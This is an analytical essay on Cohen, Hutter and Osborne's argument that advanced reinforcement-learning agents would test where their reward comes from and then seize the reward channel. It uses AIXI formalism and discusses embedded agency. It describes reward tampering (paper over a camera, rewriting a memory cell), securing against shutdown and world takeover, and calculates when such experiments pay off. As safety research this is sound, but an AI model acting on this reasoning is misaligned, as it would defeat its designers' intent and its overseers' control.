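# The boundary between agent and world in the distal and proximal accounts of reward

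## What are the distal and proximal hypotheses, and why would an agent settle on the proximal one?

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions, receives observations and a numerical reward, and learns to maximize its total reward. The designers choose the reward to represent something they want, such as a satisfied customer. A chain of physical things (a sensor, a keyboard, a wire), called the reward channel, carries the number to the agent. An agent that can reason about where its reward comes from can explain the same numbers in two ways. Under the distal hypothesis, reward equals the distant feature of the world that the designers meant it to measure. Under the proximal hypothesis, reward equals the state of some link in the channel nearer the agent, such as what a camera sees.

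Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will take both hypotheses seriously, test them, settle on the proximal one and then take control of the reward signal. Their argument is theoretical and concerns an idealised agent.

### Rewards, hypotheses and weights

At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and then the environment returns a percept $e_t$. The environment is everything modeled as responding to the agent's actions. A percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, which is usually between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts before step $t$ make up the history, $h_{<t}$.

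A chess program can start with the rules and work out from them what each move would do. Nobody can write down the rules of the real world in that way, so an agent that acts there has to learn from its history how actions lead to rewards. A Bayesian agent does this by keeping a stock of hypotheses. Each hypothesis, or world model, is a rule $\nu$ that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the next action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write the agent's weight on a hypothesis as

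$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(o_k r_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The first factor, $w(\nu)$, is the prior, the hypothesis's weight before any evidence. The product measures how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. At every step the agent multiplies the weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the percept that followed. If one hypothesis gave that percept probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the ratio of the first's weight to the second's grows ninefold. If two hypotheses gave the same probability to every percept so far, the ratio of their weights still equals the ratio of their priors, however many steps have passed.

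AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is the limiting case of such an agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces its parts to the thinkers behind them. Epicurus taught that one should discard no hypothesis consistent with the evidence, so AIXI keeps, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer could simulate. Ockham preferred simple hypotheses, so each environment starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. One extra bit halves the weight. Bayes supplies the updating, and Richard Bellman's equation supplies the planning. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a general formula for the best policy under any such belief. For AIXI it comes to

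$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

where $m$ is the last step and $\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces those percepts if the agent takes those actions. The bracket adds up future reward. The sum on the far right mixes all the hypotheses, and because it runs over past percepts as well as future ones, a hypothesis that fitted the past badly contributes little. The alternating sums and maxima are the planning: average over what might come back, then take the best reply.

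In the formula, the choice of $a_{t+1}$ comes after the percept $e_t$ and before the sum over $\nu$, so it can depend on what the agent has just seen but not on which hypothesis is true. An action can therefore be worth taking purely because the percept it brings will help the agent choose better later.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, since no program can compute $K(\nu)$ in general, but AIXI is useful as a standard. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with the simple ones weighted more heavily. This is why Cohen and his co-authors reason about idealised agents. If systems improve by getting better at collecting reward, the ideal collector is a partial guide to where they are heading.

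### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen begins his argument by assuming away a hard problem. He supposes there is a magic box that always correctly displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The natural plan is to show this number to an agent and have the agent learn which actions raise it.

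One interviewer asked why the designers could not simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that the agent has actions and observations, and a sentence typed into the computer has no obvious place in the procedure by which it selects actions. He does not think such a program is impossible, but he has seen no convincing proposal for one. So the number has to reach the agent by some physical route. In the example, a camera points at the box, and a character recognition program reads the digits and sends them to the agent as its reward. Economic statistics sent over the internet would also have to arrive by a physical route.

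The agent now looks back over its history. Two hypotheses fit:

- $\mu_{\text{dist}}$: the reward equals the number that the box displays.
- $\mu_{\text{prox}}$: the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

A hypothesis about the wire behind the camera, which Cohen mentions, would fit too, but two hypotheses are enough to show the argument. The names "distal" and "proximal" come from what philosophers call the problem of distal content, roughly the puzzle of why a mental state should be about a far-off object when it responds just as reliably to the light arriving at the eye.

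If nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have matched at every step. Both hypotheses have therefore given the same probability to every reward, so the weighting rule leaves the ratio of their weights at its prior value, and more data of the same sort will not change it. Cohen goes further and says that if the agent never interrupts the channel, one should call the two hypotheses equally correct. Their predictions differ only for actions the agent has not yet taken.

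One such action is to put a sheet of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. Say the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1. Then $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ predicts a reward of 0.6 and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ predicts a reward of 1. The recognition program reads the 1 on the paper, and the agent receives a reward of 1. The distal hypothesis gave that percept a probability of zero or close to it, so its weight collapses. This is a separating experiment, an action for which two hypotheses predict different percepts. The short version of the argument in The Conversation adds that the agent will remember the episode, so from then on its past rewards will not all match the number on the box.

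The reward had to follow the camera because the designers built the channel so that the reward came through the camera. Cohen and colleagues claim in their abstract that, in general, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", and that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers. The paper experiment can still tell the two hypotheses apart, because it can produce evidence against the distal one. A reward that doesn't match the box counts against $\mu_{\text{dist}}$. Only a reward that reached the agent without any message carrying it could count against every proximal hypothesis, but every reward arrives by a message.

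### An earlier version, with a keyboard in Oxford

Two years earlier, in an appendix they label informal, Cohen and Hutter had described the same pair of hypotheses without the magic box. A Bayesian agent with a rich enough set of world models may include one that simulates the real world in great detail and sets reward equal to whatever number someone enters at a particular keyboard in Oxford. If an operator does score the agent at that keyboard, this model gains a good deal of weight. Under this model, the best plan is to take over the keyboard, if feasible. A more benign model simulates the same world in the same detail but sets reward equal to how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying the takeover, because it could find out which model is right and adjust its strategy.

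Researchers call such behaviour wireheading, or reward tampering. The agent raises its reward signal by interfering with the process that produces or carries it, and the method can be simple. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the reward depends on a camera that detects smiles, and the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the sensor.

The keyboard version is the more realistic of the two because human judgement replaces an infallible display. It also shows that the argument depends less on the box's magic than it might seem. The problem remains even when the box removes any doubt about whether the designers measure the right thing.

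### The six assumptions

In the interview Cohen sets out the assumptions in this order:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds each. To score well it has to guess early what earns points, check the guess, and spend the remaining rounds exploiting it.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands what information is worth.
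3. The agent does not start out thinking the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost little. A brilliant agent can usually think of a cheap one.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some way of gaining lasting control over its reward probably exists. Cohen says plainly that he means taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

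The first four assumptions lead the agent to experiment with the sheet of paper and believe $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, and the last two explain why that belief leads to catastrophe. If people catch the agent tampering in a small way, they will switch it off and it will lose its reward, so it also has to secure itself against them. The agent is never secure enough to stop. If more energy can cut the chance of losing the signal from one in a million to one in ten million, using that energy raises expected reward. Even a defence against comets is worth building, though humans need some of the same energy to grow food.

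One of the interviewers wondered whether the difference between the two hypotheses matters much here, since an agent devoted to the number on the box would also have reason to fear interference. Cohen agreed that an agent sure of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, to make certain that everything goes well. But the box is defined as tracking how good the world is, so an agent that succeeded in raising its number would have done good. And if the distal source of reward is a person's satisfaction, a takeover might well displease that person, which would give an agent that believed the distal hypothesis a reason to avoid one. So the choice between the hypotheses does matter, even though an agent can have other reasons to seek control.

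Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, even though the assumption seems obviously true of competent agents. The agent, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, gathers its most probable hypotheses until together they account for a fixed share of its belief, say 95%, and then judges each plan by the worst outcome any of them predicts. If the set includes both the keyboard hypothesis and the benign one, seizing the keyboard scores no higher than the benign hypothesis predicts, which is presumably very low because the operators would be unhappy. The agent therefore leaves the keyboard alone and never learns which hypothesis is true. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that do test their hypotheses, even without special effort to make them do so.

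The third assumption is the most open to dispute, and Cohen says that it holds for some agents and fails for others. He thinks it fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a short hypothesis. The proximal hypothesis has to include much more: that there is a planet Earth, that a computer on it is simulating a chess game, and that reward arrives when this computer evaluates the game as won. Under a prior like AIXI's, thirty extra bits of description cut a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a billion. A rational planner with such a prior would spend no time wondering which hypothesis is true. It would also struggle to run the experiment, since it can only move pieces, and Cohen has trouble imagining how pawn moves could send a message to the people watching.

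An agent that works in the world at large already needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and the people who run them to do its job. With that model, the description of "what the camera sees" is hardly longer than that of "what the box displays", so the two hypotheses have similar prior probabilities.

An interviewer suggested that the designers could restore the agent's preference for the distal hypothesis by holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen supposes that the designers do this by pressing a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward equals what the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which is slightly longer but fits just as well. Enough interventions of this kind might create a large bias against the proximal hypothesis, and Cohen would like others to investigate whether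 they could. Neither he nor the interviewer has a figure for the description length of either hypothesis. Calling the two "comparably plausible" is a judgement about how an advanced agent would encode the world. A reader who thinks that such agents will have strong built-in convictions about their tasks can reject the conclusion at this point without disputing any later step.

### What a test is worth

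A calculation with invented numbers shows how assumptions two, three and four work together. Suppose an agent has 10,000 steps left. If it continues as it is, it receives a reward of 0.6 per step, whichever hypothesis is true. If $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ is true and the agent takes control of the reward signal, it receives 1.0 per step. Finding out which hypothesis is true takes ten steps, with no reward. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to $\mu_{\text{prox}}$.

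Without the test the agent earns $0.6 \times 10{,}000 = 6{,}000$. With the test it has 9,990 steps left. If the distal hypothesis turns out true, it goes back to work and earns $0.6\times 9{,}990 = 5{,}994$ in total, a loss of 6. If the proximal hypothesis turns out true, it earns 9,990, a gain of 3,990. The expected total with the test is

$$5{,}994 + 3{,}996\,p,$$

which exceeds 6,000 as soon as

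$$p > \frac{6}{3{,}996}\approx 0.0015.$$

So the test is worthwhile even if the agent assigns a probability of only about 0.15% to the proximal hypothesis. At even odds, the test raises the expected total from 6,000 to 7,992.

For a horizon of $H$ steps, the threshold is $15/(H-10)$. An agent with 1,000 steps left needs a belief of about 1.5%, and one with 100 steps left needs nearly 17%. With 25 or fewer, the test is never worth running, even for an agent certain of what it will find. This is why Cohen treats short-sighted agents as an exception: an experiment uses up a large part of the time they care about, so assumption four fails. The chess program fails to meet the threshold because it gives $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ too little probability. At odds of a billion to one against $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, the same test would require a horizon of some 15 billion steps.

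The calculation leaves out a risk that Cohen raises elsewhere in the interview, which is that people may notice the test and switch the agent off. Suppose the test brings a probability $q$ of permanent shutdown, with no reward afterward. This multiplies the expected total with the test by $1-q$. An agent at even odds should then still test as long as $q$ is below about 25%, but an agent with a belief of 1% should refrain once $q$ passes roughly 0.6%. The experiment must therefore also carry little risk of shutdown. Assumption four seems safe for an experiment with a sheet of paper that nobody sees. It seems much less safe for taking over the operators' keyboard, the experiment in the Oxford version, at least until the agent is strong enough not to worry about the operators.

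### An agent outside the world

The argument so far treats the agent as something that receives a number and thinks about where it came from. AIXI's formula describes exactly this arrangement. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI is like a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not live inside the game. A dualistic model is one in which the agent's computation lies outside the environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels for actions and percepts.

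The magic box story implicitly assumes this arrangement. The box, the camera and the sheet of paper are all in the world, but the agent that weighs $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ against $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ doesn't have to be for the story to work. A real system would run on a computer in the same building as the camera, and an agent able to cover the lens might also be able to reach the memory that holds its history or the circuit that stores its reward. Such an agent is embedded, meaning that it is a physical part of the world it models and acts on.

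If the argument works only for an agent outside the world, its conclusion may have little bearing on machines that anyone could build. For the argument to apply to an embedded agent, that agent must face a well-defined choice between the two hypotheses. This requires that the hypotheses make different predictions, that the agent can tell them apart, that they lead to different actions, and that there is a fact about which one the agent acts on. When the camera is in the world and AIXI is outside it, a sheet of paper satisfies the first two conditions, the seizure of the signal satisfies the third, and the weights in the formula satisfy the fourth. Each condition is harder to take for granted when the agent's actions can change its own sensors, memory and calculations.

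## Which separations between agent, reward channel and world does the argument assume?

An agent can be separate from its world in more than one way, and a machine inside the world may keep some of these separations. Most of the dualism in Cohen and colleagues' argument is in the notation for an environment, so it helps to start there to see which separations they rely on.

### What the double bar means

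AIXI's formula writes the probability of a sequence of percepts as $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, with a double bar. An ordinary conditional probability, written with a single bar, comes from a joint distribution over the variables on both sides. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no joint distribution here. The environment takes a string of actions as input and assigns probabilities only to the percepts.

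A tiny environment from Wyeth and Hutter shows the difference. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the environment returns a reward equal to the action. So $\nu(0\,\|\,0)=1$ and $\nu(1\,\|\,1)=1$. The two numbers add up to 2, and after $t$ steps the total is $2^t$, so they cannot be the probabilities of histories. To get the probability of a history, one has to add a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks the next action from the history, and multiply:

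$$P(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

Environments of this kind are "chronological", meaning that a percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

The product defines a dualistic model precisely. The model has a fixed set of actions, a fixed set of percepts, a policy and an environment, and the policy and environment generate every history by taking turns in this way. The environment can influence the agent's next action, because its percepts become part of the history that the policy takes as input, but it cannot change the policy. Even if a percept amounted to the message "your program has just been replaced", the old program would process that message as input and select the next action.

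AIXI plans as if the same maximizing rule will choose each of its later actions, because its formula takes a maximum at every later step. It can consider a hypothesis in which some action leads to zero reward forever, or in which the percepts stop, which Leike and Hutter mention could be read as the agent's death. But no hypothesis can describe the agent living on and choosing by a different rule. The closest is a hypothesis in which its outputs no longer have any effect.

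The reward is also always part of the percept, so the $r_t$ that AIXI adds up is whatever number arrived, regardless of what caused it. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) compares this with a setup where an external function computes the reward from the percept, and finds the two formally equivalent under mild assumptions. Neither version's formula includes what the designers wanted the number to mean. Cohen makes a similar point on the Hear This Idea podcast, describing reward as an observation that the algorithm treats as evidence about its goal.

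### Three separations

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the word "dualistic" for agents like AIXI and contrast them with embedded agents. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it consists of the same kind of parts as everything else. For the argument about reward, it is useful to pull apart three assumptions that people often run together:

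1. The agent's computation lies outside the world, so that nothing in the environment runs, interrupts or rewrites the policy.
2. The channels have a fixed meaning. The symbol $a_t$ always stands for the action that the policy chose, and $e_t$ for what the agent received.
3. The reward channel is secure, so that the reward follows its intended source whatever the agent does.

A chess program satisfies all three for practical purposes, which may be why they seem like one assumption. But the definition of a dualistic model requires only that the agent's computation happen outside the world and that its channels be fixed. It doesn't limit how the environment produces the reward. One of AIXI's hypotheses can be a detailed simulation of a laboratory in which a sheet of paper in front of a camera brings a reward of 1. AIXI could discover this and exploit it in its plans, even though its computation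 happens outside the world.

The example of the box and the camera works this way. Cohen and his co-authors drop the assumption of a secure channel, because the example is about an agent that can tamper with it, and keep the other two assumptions. The sheet of paper changes the number that arrives, but not which number counts as the reward, what the agent remembers of earlier steps, or how it will choose its next action.

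In the interview, one of the hosts asked whether an agent that could build a defence against comets could also alter its own code. Cohen agreed that it could, but said that such actions would not score well under the proximal hypothesis. He added that taking the computer apart might endanger the agent's ability to keep acting effectively. So he accepts that the computer is an object in the world, but he judges what happens to it from the standpoint of a planner whose way of choosing stays fixed.

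Other researchers have dropped the other assumptions. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt studied models in which the environment, or a human, may override the agent's action. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a summary of their article, some standard agents may ignore the possibility of an override, depending on their training objective. The override leaves the agent's policy unchanged, but the action chosen may differ from the one carried out, so it matters which of them "the action" means. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) drop the assumption that the agent is computed outside its environment, and consider an agent that the environment computes and can modify.

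### Is the idealisation harmless?

A critic can accept that tampering fits inside a dualistic model and still deny that the conclusion carries over to real machines. The hypotheses $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ are both functions from actions to percept probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent has no such function, because the environment contains the agent and its action is just another fact about that environment. If there is no such function, the two hypotheses cannot differ in their predictions. The idealisation also gets worse as the agent becomes more powerful. It matters little for a program that can only move chess pieces, and most for the kind of agent the argument is about, which can act anywhere in the building that houses its own processor.

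The best reply is that people are embedded too, and they can still test what their rewards depend on. A saleswoman can wonder whether her bonus depends on what she sells or on the figures her manager sees, and she can find out by altering the figures, without a theory of how her brain fits into physics. During the few steps of the paper experiment, the agent's processor and memory work as they did before, so a model that leaves them out of the world will predict the result correctly. Cohen only requires the agent to form hypotheses at least as well as a person does.

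This reply seems right about the experiment but is less convincing about what comes afterward. An agent that means to control its reward for a very long time has to maintain, protect and eventually replace its own hardware, and a model in which the hardware cannot affect the policy represents this poorly. Treating the agent's computation as outside the world is therefore a small approximation while the agent is finding out where its reward comes from, but a much larger one once it starts securing that reward permanently.

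### Who decides where the line goes?

In their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This differs from the discussion so far, in which the line between agent and environment has looked like a fact that a model can get right or wrong. Under their rule, an animal's muscles and sense organs belong to its environment, and so does the system in its brain that produces reward, even though all of these are part of its body. They count the computation of reward as external because it defines the task.

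The rule makes good sense as engineering, but it comes close to assuming by definition that the reward channel is secure. If an agent took over the channel so thoroughly that it could set its reward to any value, the rule, read literally, would make the signal part of the agent, because the agent could change it arbitrarily. Cohen and his co-authors treat the agent's power over its reward as an open question about the world, so they cannot use that power to define the boundary between agent and world.

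*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies a program that plays video games and shrinks each screen image before processing it. One can count the shrinking as part of either the environment or the agent. The optimal value function, which gives the reward to expect from each action if the agent plays perfectly afterward, generally differs between the two descriptions, but many learning algorithms behave identically under both.

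In his minimal example, two situations, A and B, come up equally often, and the only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell them apart and always predicts 0.5. If the boundary between agent and world is drawn so that A and B are distinct states of the environment, the prediction is wrong in both, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of only $0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$, which is uninformative because no reward is below zero. If the step that merges A and B is instead counted as part of the environment, the agent faces a single situation with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction is then exactly right, and the same theorem guarantees 0.5, although the program and its earnings have not changed.

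We can also move the line in the camera example. If we draw it behind the character recognition program, the agent receives a number and has to work out that it depends on what the camera sees. If we draw it at the lens, the image is the percept and the recognition program belongs to the agent. The agent then computes the reward from the image, so the proximal hypothesis is true by construction. The distal hypothesis becomes the claim that the image always shows the number on the box, which a sheet of paper in front of the lens still refutes. Moving the line doesn't change the outcome of the experiment, but it changes how much the agent has to learn, and so how complicated the proximal hypothesis is. Unlike the player in Jiang's case, who cannot interfere with the shrinking of the images, Cohen's agent may be able to reach the parts that the line passes through.

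In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. The frame must specify where the boundary lies, which variables to use in deciding whether the system causes its own actions, what counts as really having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They illustrate the boundary with an example from Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick may count it as part of the body or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, and say that their argument is philosophical and that a formal proof is still to come.

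It does not follow that an embedded agent's choice between the hypotheses is arbitrary as well. Once the paper is up, the wire carries a 1 wherever anyone draws the line between agent and world, so the result of the paper experiment does not depend on that line. The simplicity of a hypothesis depends more on where the line is drawn.

### Simple on which machine?

The argument needs the two hypotheses to start out about equally plausible, and for an agent like AIXI plausibility means the length of a program. That length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the program runs. An invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

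$$|K_U(\nu)-K_V(\nu)|\le c\quad\text{for every }\nu.$$

The constant $c$ is roughly the length of a program that translates between the machines, so changing the machine can shift the gap between the lengths of $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ by up to $2c$. A shift of thirty bits turns even odds into about a billion to one, and a translator between two ordinary programming languages may well need thousands of bits. The theorem's bound is therefore far too loose to show that the gap stays small, although the actual shift may be less than $2c$.

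For a system that only predicts, the constant hardly matters, because a different machine costs it at most a limited number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable protection. Their main example is what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as one that does its work and never touches the camera. Let $\xi$ be AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses. Now define a special environment $\nu_\pi$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays zero reward forever once it departs from $\pi$. Combine the two:

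$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is still a legitimate universal prior, since every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same percepts, so the odds between them stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it can collect reward only if $\nu_\pi$ is false, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is just under 0.01. An agent that expects 0.6 from its ordinary work will therefore never depart from $\pi$ to run the experiment of holding up the sheet of paper, even though it plans rationally and has plenty of time.

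In another construction, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, each program first scrambles the agent's actions, and the programs together cover every possible scrambling. The scramblings average out, so the expected percepts don't depend on the actions and everything the agent could do looks equally good. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural because it has no short programs. A reader may also find the dogmatic prior unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural machine that would rule such cases out.

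*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers the usual defence that the choice of machine matters only when there is little data. That works for prediction but doesn't help here, because the two hypotheses differ only about untried actions. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not of those it doesn't take.

A better suggestion in the same treatise is to give the system a large stock of background knowledge before it starts. An agent that knows how cameras work can predict that a sheet of paper will change the image. To keep believing $\mu_{\text{dist}}$, it would have to suppose that this camera is an exception. Such knowledge should favour the proximal hypothesis on most machines, perhaps so strongly that the agent hardly needs the experiment. This fits Cohen's view that the hypotheses become comparable only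 for agents that already understand the infrastructure around them, and it may make his conclusion easier to reach than he claims.

Exploration is another remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent occasionally draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the dogmatic example, about one draw in a hundred would come from $\xi$ and might free the agent from its fear. A proximal hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion would come up only about once in a billion draws. An exploring agent may therefore eventually reach the experiment whatever its machine, but the choice of machine can determine whether this happens within a realistic lifetime.

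Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, treats Leike and Hutter's result as a symptom of a wider mistake he calls computational dualism, which is treating intelligence as software separate from the hardware that runs it. If $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it and $f_3$ is the world, then what happens is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so any claim about how well $f_1$ performs by itself depends on an interpreter that the claim leaves out. By the same reasoning, the claim that "neither hypothesis is much simpler" is incomplete unless the interpreter is specified.

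Bennett describes the analogy as very informal, and it does stretch the theorem, since Leike and Hutter vary a mathematical machine inside the prior, not a chip. Still, his point helps the argument about reward. A physical agent comes with an interpreter, because its circuits and learning method make some hypotheses easy to represent and others hard. For that agent, the relative simplicity of $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ could therefore be a matter of fact, though no one has measured it. For AIXI in the abstract, it depends on the choice of machine, which the theory leaves open. An embedded agent may therefore face a better-defined choice between the two models than a dualistic agent does, at least until it starts to modify its own hardware.

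### Four tests for a well-defined choice

The four conditions for a well-defined choice now become precise enough to serve as tests.

1. The hypotheses differ in prediction. There must be some history $h$ and action $a$ for which $\mu_{\text{dist}}(\cdot\mid ha)\neq\mu_{\text{prox}}(\cdot\mid ha)$. Both hypotheses have to refer to the same actions and percepts, so the channels need a fixed meaning at least for the step in question. The reward channel must also be insecure, or the two numbers would always match.
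2. The agent can tell them apart. It has to be able to take such an action, receive the result and keep a record that it can use later. A chess program, confined to moving pieces, fails. An agent whose experiment also scrambled its memory would fail for another reason: its weights might change, but not because of what it had observed.
3. The hypotheses lead to different actions, which means that no single policy is best under both. An agent that learned that its reward follows the camera, but never got another chance to reach the camera or anything behind it, would do the same work either way.
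4. There is a fact about which hypothesis the agent acts on. Many real systems, unlike AIXI, have no list of hypotheses with weights attached, and their past behaviour may not settle the matter. Abel and colleagues cite a classic result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does, so one needs some further principle, or an intervention, to say what it is pursuing. An agent that has worked honestly in a room with no access to the camera fits both hypotheses equally well. To pass this test, something in its makeup has to settle what it would do if someone unlocked the door.

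## How close to the agent can the source of its reward lie?

The sheet of paper refutes the distal hypothesis, but it does not prove that reward equals what the camera sees, because feeding a false number into the wire behind the camera could refute that claim too. Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview that one could think of a whole class of such hypotheses. "Proximal" therefore names a series of hypotheses, and what the agent does might depend on how close to itself it places the source of reward.

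### From the box to the choice

Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the recognition program behind the camera sends that number down a wire. The computer at the other end stores the number in a memory cell. The program that chooses actions then reads the cell and uses the number as its reward. The links before the last one give four hypotheses:

- $\mu_{\text{dist}}$: reward equals the number that the box displays.
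- $\mu_{\text{cam}}$: reward equals the number that the camera sees. This is the hypothesis called $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ so far.
- $\mu_{\text{wire}}$: reward equals the number that comes out of the wire at the computer's end.
- $\mu_{\text{cell}}$: reward equals the number in the memory cell.

Other ways of giving reward involve similar causal chains. Cohen imagines a chatbot that is certain that its reward consists of hearing a person say things like "perfect, that's great". He thinks it could still be open-minded about what causes it to hear those words, and could consider the hypothesis that it only has to change what the microphone picks up. So even an agent with a strong built-in conviction about its reward may have several links in the chain that it could treat as the source.

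The table gives each hypothesis's prediction when the agent changes one link and the box still displays 0.6. A cut wire delivers a 0.

| Intervention | $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ | $\mu_{\text{cam}}$ | $\mu_{\text{wire}}$ | $\mu_{\text{cell}}$ | Reward received | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper showing 1 over the lens | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ from the rest |
| Cut wire | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{cam}}$ from $\mu_{\text{wire}}$ and $\mu_{\text{cell}}$ |
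| Cell rewritten to hold 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | $\mu_{\text{cell}}$ from the rest |
| Choice rule rewritten | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | unclear | nothing |

In the first three rows, the intervention leaves the earlier links unchanged and affects the later ones. If we number the links from 0 (the box) to 3 (the cell), a change at link $k$ separates the hypotheses about links $i$ and $j$, with $i<j$, exactly when $i<k\le j$. The evidence always counts against the hypothesis about the link farther from the agent. Intervening with the paper therefore doesn't show whether the camera, the wire or the cell is the true source, and the agent would need all three interventions to tell the four hypotheses apart.

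The last row is different because the hypotheses don't settle what reward the agent receives. Suppose the agent rewrites its choice rule to count every reward as 1, whatever the cell holds. If the cell holds 0.6, one could say that the agent received 0.6 and miscounted it, or that it received 1. The hypotheses predict what a fixed choice rule will receive, and that rule is no longer running. A dualistic model has no action that rewrites the choice rule.

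### When two hypotheses are one

Few agents could carry out every intervention in the table. If an agent can reach the lens but nothing behind it, for example, $\mu_{\text{cam}}$, $\mu_{\text{wire}}$ and $\mu_{\text{cell}}$ predict the same percepts whatever it does. In general, two hypotheses differ for an agent only if some policy available to it would produce different percepts under the two.

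The proof is short. Suppose that for every string of actions the agent can take, and every string of percepts,

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\nu'(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Every policy then produces the same histories with the same probabilities under $\nu$ and $\nu'$, by the product formula for histories. So no evidence can change the ratio of their weights, every policy has the same expected reward under both, and the same policies are best. Conversely, if the two sides differ for some string of actions, a policy that plays that string will produce different percepts.

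A hypothesis in AIXI's mixture is a rule for predicting percepts. For an agent that can only reach the lens, the camera, wire and cell hypotheses are the same rule described in three ways. The agent therefore can't believe one of them rather than another, let alone find out which is true.

The same reasoning shows that the series ends at the last link that some action can change, since this is the nearest link to the agent that a useful hypothesis can concern. The hypothesis that reward equals whatever arrives at the agent's input is true by definition in a dualistic model, where $r_t$ is the number that arrives there. It corresponds to the table's column for the reward received, against which we check the other columns, but it doesn't predict anything. An agent told that its reward is the number at its input still doesn't know whether to improve the world, cover the lens or open the computer.

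This narrows the claim by Cohen and colleagues that no observation can refute the proximal explanation. A cut wire refutes $\mu_{\text{cam}}$. The claim holds only for the statement at the end of the series, which no observation can refute because it rules nothing out.

### Worlds that an agent cannot tell apart

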